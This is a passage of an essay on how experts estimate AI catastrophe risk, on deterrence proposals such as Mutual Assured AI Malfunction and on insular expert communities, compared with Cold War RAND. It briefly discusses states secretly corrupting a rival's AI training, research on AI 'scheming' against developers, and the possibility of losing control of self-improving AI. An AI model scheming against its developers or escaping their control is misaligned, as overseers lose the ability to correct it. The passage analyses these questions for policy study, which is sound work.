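The Forecasting Research Institute tried pooling judgments instead. Its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of forecasting events such as elections and wars. For months they made forecasts, exchanged arguments and tried to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider it the best exercise of its kind, report the participants' estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

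| Group | 25th percentile (per cent) | Median (per cent) | 75th percentile (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25 | 3 | 12 |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38 | 1 |

Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid for persuasion. In a follow-up study, many of the disagreements stemmed from differences in worldview that went well beyond AI. The median of such answers summarises the group's views but does not cancel out errors the members share.

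A larger survey by the research group AI Impacts in late 2023 asked 2,778 AI researchers for the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median answer was 5 per cent, and between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more, depending on the wording. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the group's surveys, partly because researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to reply. Individual experts are further apart. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has put the chance of extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, has put the risk below 0.01 per cent, at least a thousand times lower. The surveys predate most of the progress of 2025 and 2026.

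The Institute reviewed the tournament in 2025, when some of the short-term forecasts could be checked. Superforecasters had put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by then at 2.3 per cent, and experts had put it at 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups had also underestimated scores on other AI benchmarks, the superforecasters by more. Across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, and people who had done well on the short-term questions were about as worried about extinction as those who had done badly.

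Narayanan and Kapoor had advised anyone using the tournament's numbers to prefer the superforecasters'. The later scores weaken that advice, because the superforecasters, who were less worried about AI, had also been more wrong about how fast it would improve. But the scores don't show that the experts' 3 per cent was right, since someone can predict that AI will win a gold medal in mathematics without knowing whether it would kill everyone.

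### Which inputs anyone can check

As in the nuclear calculations, each of these models combines measurements, estimates and judgments that nobody has been able to test.

| Model | Measured | Estimated | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Price of computing | Computation in the brain | Which anchor applies |
| *AI 2027* | Success on timed tasks | Doubling time, present speed-up of research | Future shape of the curve, horizon a superhuman coder needs |
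| Carlsmith's premises | None | Incentives, date of capable AI | Whether AI would seize power and keep it |
| Tournament | Accuracy on questions already due | Benchmarks a few years ahead | Chance of extinction by 2100 |

Events will test the entries in the last column for *AI 2027* within a few years, and have already tested its early predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by AI Futures Project, found that quantitative progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. By August 2026 AI Futures Project put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent. The Cold War is only a partial precedent for this, because checking missile forecasts against the facts in 1961 took years and depended on secret intelligence, whereas anyone can now compare an AI forecast with published results.

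*AI 2027*'s forecast was too fast, but many others were too slow. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found time horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours with a 50% success rate, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Extending the seven-month doubling trend from that month would have predicted about seven hours. The comparison is rough because METR had added new, harder tasks, but that change alone probably doesn't explain a fourfold shortfall over twenty months.

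Measurement is getting harder. People must be timed on the tasks, and *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. The existing human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but that a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) showed that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A straight line on METR's chart therefore need not mean steady progress in ability.

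It is also unclear how far the horizons apply outside the tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of them useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks from its staff that would take a person two to four hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) calculates that at 80 per cent reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's tests are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data. Real assignments are messier than test tasks, so some gap is unsurprising. But the agents' success rate on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, so the gap is better evidence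 against particular forecast dates than against rapid progress.

### Should governments use the probabilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept most of this kind of forecasting but object to using probabilities of extinction in public policy. Like Rapoport on nuclear war, they point out that we have no record of similar events to estimate the probability from. Astronomers can calculate the risk from large asteroids because physics connects it to the frequency of small ones, but nobody has such a theory for AI. Forecasters therefore have to rely on intuition, which people may trust if the forecaster has a good record.

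They then argue that a good forecasting record can't help here either. Suppose many possible disasters each have a one in a million chance of happening, and a forecaster puts each chance at 1 per cent. Under the Brier score, which squares the difference between forecast and outcome, the penalty for each disaster that doesn't happen is 0.0001. The penalty for a 50 per cent forecast on a single question is 0.25, as much as for 2,500 of those exaggerations. In a related example, Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a trillion forecasts to show that someone who never goes below 1 per cent is worse than a perfect forecaster. A tournament with a few dozen questions therefore can't distinguish a forecaster who is right about extinction from one who is wrong by a factor of ten thousand.

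Narayanan and Kapoor are less convincing when they argue that the estimates are probably too high. People who worry about AI may well be more likely to become AI researchers or forecasters. But Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think whoever wants to restrict people's freedom has the burden of proof. That political principle has no bearing on whether the estimates are too high or too low. They also write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. As one reader commented below the essay, they can hardly be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk.

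The AI Futures Project's reply to titotal is the best-known defence of using numbers anyway. Its team wrote that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that people cannot avoid decisions that depend on when AGI arrives. Someone who spends three years at law school is betting that lawyers will still have careers afterwards, whether or not they have thought about AI. *The practical value of flawed models*, another reply to titotal, adds that extreme uncertainty should itself imply a non-negligible chance of AGI within our lifetimes, and that most people act as though there were none.

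The same reasoning applies to governments. A safety rule might cost $10 billion a year and cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe by a tenth. If a government would pay $100 trillion to avoid the catastrophe, the rule is worth its cost when the yearly chance is above 0.1 per cent. Ministers who reject it as too expensive are acting as if the chance were lower. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the AI experts' median of 3 per cent is about 0.04 per cent a year, and their 75th percentile of 12 per cent is about 0.16 per cent, so the experts fall on both sides of that threshold. The one-tenth reduction is also a guess. The calculation shows ministers what they are assuming, but it gives them no way to justify the assumption to a company that has to pay for the rule, and Narayanan and Kapoor think a democratic government owes the company that justification.

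Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) expect that firms or regulators will have to quantify AI's risks whatever critics say. Their paper, *Dark Speculation*, proposes that one group write detailed scenarios and insurance underwriters separately estimate the likelihood and cost of each. An American terrorism insurance programme already makes insurers estimate their losses from imagined attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. But losses from a specified bomb are much easier to estimate than the chance that someone sets it off, and the paper concedes that nobody can list every way AI might cause a disaster.

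Even a reliable probability would not settle how much risk is acceptable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that this decision requires democratic deliberation, and that AI companies and safety organisations have been making it themselves. The paper draws on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the study of technological risk during the Cold War. Starr held that in a democracy the expert's job is to estimate the risk, and the public's representatives decide whether to accept it. He did recommend a limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he thought comparable to the risks of everyday life.

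Whether the risk falls within that limit depends on whose estimate is used. A 3 per cent chance of extinction by 2100 gives each person about a 390-in-a-million chance of dying from it each year, nearly four times what Starr would allow. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent comes to about 49 in a million, half of what he would allow. Starr's limit also makes no distinction between extinction and the same number of deaths in separate accidents, and many people would think extinction worse. An elected legislature could decide how much worse, but its officials would still have to choose whose estimate to compare with the limit.

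## Deterrence and arms-race arguments applied to AI

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang published "Superintelligence Strategy". The paper argues that if one country were about to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work) before anyone else, its rivals would sabotage the project. The sabotage could range from secretly corrupting the training of an AI model to bombing data centres. According to the paper, no major power would dare to bid for dominance if all of them expected such attacks in response. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers hold back because each could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

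Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would work only if states found a rival's bid for dominance intolerable, detected it in time and were able to sabotage it. The rival would also have to believe that they would carry out the sabotage, and both sides would have to keep it from turning into a war.

### Would a rival's lead be intolerable?

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) expect the danger to come from "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. A country that began a recursion might leave its rivals far behind and design weapons that could even neutralise their nuclear forces. American promises to use such a system peacefully would not reassure Russia. Even allies would be alarmed, because people might lose control of AI systems designing their own successors.

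Critics doubt that the lead would be so large. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, noted that China was only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal a leading model if it fell further back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, suggest that on a hypothetical scale of AI capability, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but perhaps not one at level 29. Recursive self-improvement by AI might open the larger gap, but they think it would also raise the chance that no government could control the resulting AI.

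A short lead could still matter if automated research made progress ten times as fast, because six months would then be worth five years at the old pace. Much of the disagreement is about how much AI will speed up AI research, which companies and outside evaluators have begun to measure. It is harder to say whether a five-year lead would let one country overpower another that had nuclear submarines. RAND's Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects capabilities to arrive unevenly and in many small steps. Many of the gains would take years to become useful, because people would still have to validate discoveries and manufacture things.

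### Could anyone see it coming?

A state can't stop a bid for dominance that it hasn't noticed. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold warns against relying on counts of chips and data centres, because better algorithms can make up for less hardware. Senior American officials said they were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had cost considerably less to develop than leading American models. A state might also act on a false alarm. If China stockpiled advanced chips for a national cloud service, officials in Washington might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and order sabotage.

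False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose 5 out of 100 foreign projects are real bids for dominance, and intelligence agencies recognise nine in ten of those but also mistake one in ten of the other 95 for bids. They would raise about 14 alarms, and nine or ten of them would be false.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond, and that states could agree to inspect one another's data centres. They add that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a false alarm does more harm when the planned response is sabotage. David Abecassis, who wrote *Refining MAIM* (2025) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worries that a recursion might take only days or weeks. States would then have to act on an earlier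 sign, which would probably also appear in more projects that are harmless.

### Could the threat work?

Hendrycks and Khoja make a stronger case that sabotage is possible. Companies train leading models on billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that it would be hard to put them underground. Security at most of these companies is lax, and improving it would take time and money.

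But it's less clear that sabotage would achieve enough. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the victim could rebuild its data centres or train its models elsewhere. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that algorithms and chips would keep improving, so developers could eventually surpass today's models without large data centres. They conclude that sabotage could delay superintelligence but probably not prevent it.

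A threat also has to make stopping more attractive than carrying on. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a country that halts its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. Suppose, for illustration, that finishing first is worth 10 points, stopping is worth nothing, and a country that carries on has a 20 per cent chance of finishing before its rivals stop it. If sabotage leaves the country no worse off than stopping would, carrying on is worth 2 points on average, so the threat fails. Sabotage deters only if it does the victim more than 2.5 points of harm beyond the loss of the programme.

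Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can be useful even against a country determined to continue. It would have to spend money on protection and might avoid the riskiest methods, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. These are good reasons to expect a slower race, but the name MAIM implies more than that. They also believe that no state would press on at all costs against such resistance, but they offer no evidence for this.

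The state making the threat also risks retaliation. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and Wildeford and Delaney suggest that Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. They also see no clear red line, because a country could approach superintelligence so gradually that no single step would justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a recursion as the red line, and argue that vague threats can deter too. For example, the United States has never specified what would provoke it to retaliate, and nobody has shut down its power grid with a cyberattack, though this doesn't show that the threat deterred anyone.

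### Could they avoid a war?

Proponents of MAIM want states to agree on an escalation ladder, running from minor sabotage up to missile strikes, so that a worried government could show its concern before doing anything drastic. They also want companies to build data centres far from cities. Rehman and colleagues expect a much less orderly "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watches the other with near paranoia.

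Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the ladder could fail if AI projects became very secure, perhaps by using AI to find and fix their own weaknesses. Cyberattacks and covert sabotage would then stop working, leaving only missiles. A supporter of MAIM therefore has a reason to oppose the best available security, even though poor security makes dangerous models easier to steal. They accept that an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war and don't claim to know which danger is greater.

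The premises are also in tension. The more decisive superintelligence would be, the stronger a rival's reason to sabotage its development, but also the stronger the leading country's reason to risk war to finish it.

### Putting odds on the premises

*Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (Delaney, December 2025) reduces the MAIM argument to three claims and estimates the probability of each. Delaney thought it 70 per cent likely that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he put the chance that it would attack American AI projects at 60 per cent and, if it attacked, the chance that the United States would back down at 60 per cent. Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent, his estimate of the chance that MAIM would slow AI development by at least six months.

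The result does not quite match Delaney's definitions. He counted the claim about Chinese attacks as true only if they delayed American AI by at least six months. By his numbers, the chance of such a delay is 42 per cent (70 per cent of 60 per cent), whether or not the United States backs down afterwards. Neither figure covers the case in which the United States never races because it expects an attack, which would be the most successful form of deterrence. Delaney mentions this possibility, and also that China is less likely to attack if it expects the Americans to hit back, but he multiplies the probabilities as if the claims were largely independent.

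Governments could test parts of every premise.

| Premise | What a government could check | What it could not check in advance |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's lead would be intolerable | Size of the present lead, how much AI speeds up research | Whether superintelligence would bring lasting dominance |
| States could detect a bid | Whether agencies foresaw earlier models such as R1 | Whether they would recognise a new kind of breakthrough |
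| They could sabotage it | Weak points, time needed to rebuild | Delay to a national project in an emergency |
| The rival would believe the threat and stop | Public commitments, responses to minor sabotage | How much expected loss would make it stop |
| The two sides could avoid war | Working hotlines, choices of players in war games | Choices of real leaders |

The amount of loss that would make a rival stop is as hard to establish as McNamara's threshold for deterring Soviet leaders.

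### Is there a race?

The usual alternative to restraint is racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, then change two of the payoffs. The table shows one country's payoffs, with the revised figures in brackets.

| | Rival does not race | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country does not race | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 4 (3) | 2 (1) |

With the original payoffs, racing is better whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for racing alone because even the winner might not gain lasting dominance. They also lower the payoff for both sides racing because hurried development makes catastrophes more likely. If racing doubled the speed of progress, for instance, safety researchers would have half as long to work with each generation of AI systems.

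Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But on the revised figures, racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Their case therefore needs something more, such as extra benefits from cooperation. If mutual restraint were worth 3.5 instead of 3, a country should hold back unless it thought the chance of its rival racing was more than one in three. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a set of game models from RAND, Root (2026) also finds that shared risks such as misuse could create conditions for cooperation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race.

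Much then depends on whether the rival really is racing. Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* warns AI researchers to establish this first, citing the missile gap, which turned out not to exist. Belfield also cites the scientists who built the atomic bomb because they feared that Hitler would get one first, although Germany had decided against a full-scale programme in June 1942. Joseph Rotblat, the only scientist to resign, did so after learning in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb project. Belfield's other example is the Soviet Union, which in the 1970s ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, at least partly because it assumed that the Americans were cheating on a treaty banning such weapons, when President Nixon had in fact ended the American programme.

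Readers objected that these mistakes are obvious only in hindsight, and that Belfield had focused on cases where people overestimated an enemy. The United States had also underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb. Belfield agreed that the bomb scientists were arguably right to start, given what they knew. He said he had meant to tell a cautionary tale, not to show which mistake was more common. His examples support looking for evidence of a race, but not assuming there is none.

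Belfield also suggested watching for leading researchers who stop publishing, large purchases and unusual uses of computing power, and a surge in government spending. By these signs, the evidence for a race to AGI was weak in 2025. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reported relatively little government investment in the most advanced systems, researchers still moving between countries, and many leading models that anyone could download. They cite work by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no sign in Chinese rhetoric or investment that China was racing to build AGI.

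The opposing case is that rivalry is intense and officials increasingly describe it as a race. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicted that the contest between the United States and China would intensify. The US government's July 2025 AI Action Plan called winning the race "imperative". In early 2026, Mazarr described a "breakneck pace of AI investment" in both countries. Belfield's signs also fit a secret government project better than a contest between companies, because companies could race one another at a speed that no government had chosen.

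Mazarr nonetheless thought that neither government was behaving as if a decisive moment were near. By most accounts, Chinese experts expected a gradual competition in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) likewise argues that AI has no finish line comparable to a working bomb. Another RAND paper, Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), suggests that even a modest advantage in coping with AI accidents could compound into a decisive one. There is good evidence that the two countries are competing hard, but much less that China is sprinting towards AGI, the belief that would justify an American sprint.

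### Is AI like a nuclear weapon?

Hendrycks and Khoja say that their critics take the comparison with MAD too literally. They argue that objections about who could retaliate, or against whom, do not apply because MAD relies on retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds. This is a fair reply to some of Wildeford and Delaney's criticisms. But if the two work so differently, the long nuclear peace is not evidence that MAIM would keep the peace. Mazarr goes further, arguing that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD. In his view, the nuclear peace held because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, whereas under MAIM both would always be ready to do so.

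In April 2026, two of Mazarr's RAND colleagues, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), drew a different lesson from the Cold War. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they argue that the United States should make its AI industry resilient and prepare defences against an adversary's AI-enabled forces. They aim to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. RAND's air-base studies had similarly looked for bomber forces that could survive an attack.

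Mazarr similarly proposes dispersing and protecting data centres so that an attack on them would achieve little, but Hendrycks and Khoja would regard a rival that did this while refusing to negotiate as belligerent. Who is right depends largely on whether a short lead would bring lasting dominance. If it would, protecting data centres would help the leader secure that dominance and leave its rivals helpless. If AI's benefits arrive gradually, threatening to bomb data centres adds a risk of war for little gain. Resilience also helps against accidents and terrorists, but it does not limit how fast companies build dangerous systems.

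Others doubt that nuclear weapons are a good model for AI. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds the comparison helpful for thinking about how much power individuals have. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually help others to harm millions. But releasing an AI model to the public has no nuclear equivalent, and the harm would come later, from the people who used it. In a podcast, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that the more urgent task is to govern AI at home before aiming for international frameworks.

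Paul Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, focuses more on how AI will affect nuclear weapons than on whether it resembles them. Many missiles and all missile submarines survive by moving and hiding. Bracken compares tracking them to how American car insurers use a phone app to learn customers' driving habits and even identify which family member is driving. AI that combined data from satellites, drones and hacked phones could find mobile targets in a similar way. If it worked against submarines, it would threaten the forces that second strikes depend on. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, finds a great deal of hype in claims that AI will transform deterrence, including MAIM. But a government that feared losing its submarines might act before anyone had shown that AI could find them.

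### Three inspections or seven

Arms control offers a more modest comparison. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so each side would need to inspect suspicious sites in the other's territory. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political rather than scientific judgments about how much uncertainty a government would tolerate and how much spying it would risk in return.

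A hypothetical example shows why science could not settle the matter. Suppose one secret test is hidden among 100 suspicious tremors a year, and inspectors choose sites at random. Three inspections would have a 3 per cent chance of finding it, and seven would have a 7 per cent chance. If better instruments cut the number of suspicious tremors to 10, the chances would rise to 30 and 70 per cent. Seismologists could improve these odds, but politicians had to decide whether a 30 per cent chance of exposure was enough and what they would concede to get a 70 per cent chance.

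Daley applies this to an agreement in which the United States and China would declare any AI training run above a certain size and let monitors check it. The two governments would again have to decide how much undetected cheating they could tolerate. More intrusive checks would reveal more commercial and military secrets, and better tools for analysing the records would expose more of those secrets as well as more violations. Opponents at home could then use any remaining uncertainty to demand more inspections.

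He calls his analogy "methodological, not strategic", because states accept such monitoring only if they share an interest in avoiding surprises. His bargain is most plausible when neither side is sure that a temporary lead would last. MAIM rests on nearly the opposite assumption, that a lead might be decisive, in which case the leading country would have little reason to accept monitoring.

In early 1963, the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and the Soviet Union offered three. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors. An AI agreement could have a similar omission if it covered large training runs, which need conspicuous data centres, but not the more efficient methods that made DeepSeek's model a surprise.

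## Closed expert communities, then and now

The RAND analysts who believed in the missile gap were clever, hard-working people who argued with one another all day. Daniel Ellsberg, who joined them in the summer of 1958, later described how such a group could be wrong about the gap, its most important premise. Haydn Belfield used Ellsberg's account in *Are you really in a race?* to warn people who work on AI risk, because the atmosphere at RAND reminded him of the one in their community.

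### RAND in the late 1950s

Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks that first summer, reading secret studies until late at night. Researchers chose their own hours, so the building's lights stayed on all night, and at lunch they talked only about work. At his first meeting, Ellsberg was the youngest person there and was supposed to take notes, but he offered an opinion. Herman Kahn told him, "You're absolutely wrong." Ellsberg was delighted. His friends had argued like this when he was an undergraduate, and he felt he had found a home.

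Daniel Ellsberg and Alain Enthoven, the youngest members of their department at RAND, did not join its extremely generous pension plan because they did not expect to live long enough to collect. Ellsberg lived to 92, but the expectation was not absurd. President Kennedy later put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Hounshell found that many RAND researchers thought they were working to save the human race.

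They also believed they understood the danger better than the generals, Congress or the President did, so they had little reason to listen when outsiders disagreed. In an interview with The Real News Network, Ellsberg recalled that his colleagues took the missile gap for granted although President Eisenhower did not believe in it, and that they looked down on him as a doddering old man who was always playing golf. Ellsberg's Air Force colleagues thought the Army and Navy were keeping their estimates of Soviet missiles low to hold down the Air Force's missile budget, and he heard the word "treasonous". That suspicion may have been fair, but the Air Force, which was RAND's main client, had a motive to keep the estimates high.

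### What blunt argument could not correct

RAND's staff disagreed about many things, including their own methods. Economists under Burton Klein studied how new weapons had been developed and concluded that technical progress was too unpredictable for anyone to plan future weapons in detail. This undermined a basic premise of systems analysis. RAND's president had encouraged the project, and Klein published its argument in *Fortune* in 1958. Kahn's colleagues also criticised him, and one considered his paper advocating shelters "undesirable" on the whole.

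Yet nearly everyone accepted the missile gap. A hypothetical example shows why so much argument did not help. Suppose five analysts review a study, and each has a 30 per cent chance of missing a mistake in it. If they work independently, the chance that all five miss it is about a quarter of 1 per cent. But if they all trust an intelligence estimate that has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, adding reviewers who also trust it does not reduce that risk. Blunt argument is good at exposing bad reasoning, but to catch a mistake in a shared estimate, somebody needs different information or a reason to doubt the estimate.

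Secrecy kept the satellite evidence of September 1961 from most people at RAND. It was classified above Top Secret, and only a handful there had the clearance to see it. Ellsberg learned of it at the Pentagon through a security lapse. He said he could not tell his colleagues because they would all have lost their access if the news had spread. In *The Doomsday Machine* he wrote that RAND took months, if not years, to accept that it had been working on the wrong problem.

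Officials who did have the new estimate were also slow to reconsider. Raymond Garthoff, an intelligence official, took part in a government review of what the estimate meant for American forces. The group concluded that the planned forces were still adequate, but nobody asked whether they might now be too large.

Albert Wohlstetter had a partial defence. He preferred the phrase "deterrent gap" to "missile gap" because his findings also covered surprise attacks by bombers and submarines. By 1975 the Soviet Union did have more land-based missiles than the United States. RAND's worry about vulnerable bombers was therefore partly premature, and much of its work on protecting them would have been sensible anyway. But Ellsberg's main complaint was that the analysts were so preoccupied with surprise attack that they neglected the dangers of the arms race and chances to limit it.

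### Money and status in AI safety

Belfield found the urgency, the sense of secret insight and the constant shop talk at RAND "strikingly similar" to what he saw among people working on AI risk. He had heard some of them talk, as people at RAND did, about not taking pensions and being willing to work for nothing. This is one insider's impression, and an intense atmosphere doesn't make a group wrong. He noticed the same atmosphere in accounts of the Manhattan Project, whose scientists were mistaken about the German bomb but right that they could build one. The comparison is more useful if the AI safety field also shares the conditions that let RAND's error persist, such as common sources of money and information.

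The largest funder of AI safety was also the source of two of the field's most influential models. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists about $566 million of giving in 2025, of which $409 million, or 72 per cent, came from Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy. The figures are rough, and Coefficient's total includes some work on other catastrophes. Ajeya Cotra was working at Open Philanthropy when she estimated when powerful AI would arrive, as was Joseph Carlsmith when he estimated how dangerous it would be.

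Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, describes what such dependence does to charities in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026). He has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. If Coefficient Giving's staff overlook something, a charity working on it may have no other funder to approach. Lewars wants several funders of similar size, and acknowledges that he would benefit from this as an adviser and fund manager. He also gives a good argument against his proposal, which is that a harmful project is more likely to find a funder that likes it when there are more independent funders.

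Under Manifund's forecasts for 2026, Coefficient's share would fall to 54 per cent at most, but new funds do not always bring new donors. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient's two main backers, is also funding nearly half of this year's main round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The second-largest giver in the forecasts is the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI.

RAND's history suggests that a single funder doesn't necessarily control what researchers conclude, since RAND defied the Air Force over what to study. A funder may have more influence over who enters the field and what they read. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that how the field recruits people and how it produces knowledge reinforce each other. They describe a hypothetical student who joins a campus group, reads the philosopher Nick Bostrom's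 book *Superintelligence*, follows the field's web forums and takes a job building language models. By then, the same community has supplied the student's reading, friends and career advice. Agreement could spread this way, though people in medicine or economics also learn their profession's assumptions from those who train them.

Prestige matters too. *AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the field for rewarding "lone genius" technical contributions more than building organisations. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and its donors dominate AI safety funding. The essay also credits the culture with rewarding careful reasoning. RAND rewarded it too, but the missile gap was a mistake about how many missiles existed, which nobody could have corrected by reasoning alone.

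### Arguing in public

AI safety researchers publish most of their disagreements, whereas RAND's analysts could not have debated the missile estimates in public. Anyone could read the critique of *AI 2027*'s timeline model, and the forecasters paid the critic for finding errors. Safety researchers disagree about basics, including how soon dangerous AI will arrive, whether states should threaten to sabotage one another's projects, and which research is worth doing. Dan Hendrycks, for example, has called the field's enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability (working out what the internal parts of an AI model do) "misguided".

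Public argument still may not reach many people outside the group. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that researchers often skip academic journals and conferences because they are too slow. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, has collected their reasons, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." The article cites researchers who compare studies of "scheming", where an AI secretly works against its developers, with attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language. They fear that a close-knit group looking for rogue behaviour will read too much into ambiguous results, as the ape researchers did. Funders, evaluators and company staff often share friends, former employers and partners, though the people Transformer spoke to thought they generally handled these ties in good faith. Coefficient Giving is the magazine's main funder,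 so its money pays for at least some published criticism of the field.

The field was isolated partly because most academics dismissed it as a fringe concern until recently. A small group that ignores its critics can preserve mistaken ideas, but also sound ones until other people take them seriously. For instance, the field's belief in rapid AI progress has held up better than the superforecasters' doubts.

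Nuclear specialists have made a different complaint. On a podcast, Jeffrey Lewis, a nuclear weapons expert, said effective altruists' work on nuclear risk was as misguided as Strategic Air Command's original approach to the weapons. He thought correcting their work would take an outreach effort the size of RAND. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum replied that Lewis had identified no specific errors, and that specialist knowledge makes surprisingly little difference to forecasting accuracy. Lewis then joined the discussion in a more conciliatory tone, saying he did not think the community's work was amateurish and blaming specialists like himself for giving it poor data.

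Specialists did no better than superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, which suggests that the forum member was right about forecasting. But someone who has never studied how a missile force receives its orders can make well-calibrated forecasts about war and still overlook a way for a war to start. The exchange calculations had a similar gap, since they included surviving missiles but not the headquarters that had to launch them. Effective altruists therefore have good reason to consult people like Lewis, even if they keep making their own forecasts.

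### Secrecy and candour at AI companies

AI companies keep far more to themselves than the researchers who argue on public forums do. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's publication review was an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who mostly commented on how a paper would look. Some researchers avoided projects they expected the company to block. Another former researcher thought OpenAI demanded much less evidence for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its drawbacks. Both accounts come from people who left the company, but the review process they describe could mislead outsiders even if every published paper were accurate.

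Companies also use models that outsiders never see. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed Model 2, which its staff used heavily and which it had no plans to release (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)). That month OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out dangerous hacking abilities. Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its report (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). Outsiders could at least see that the two companies had reached different conclusions.

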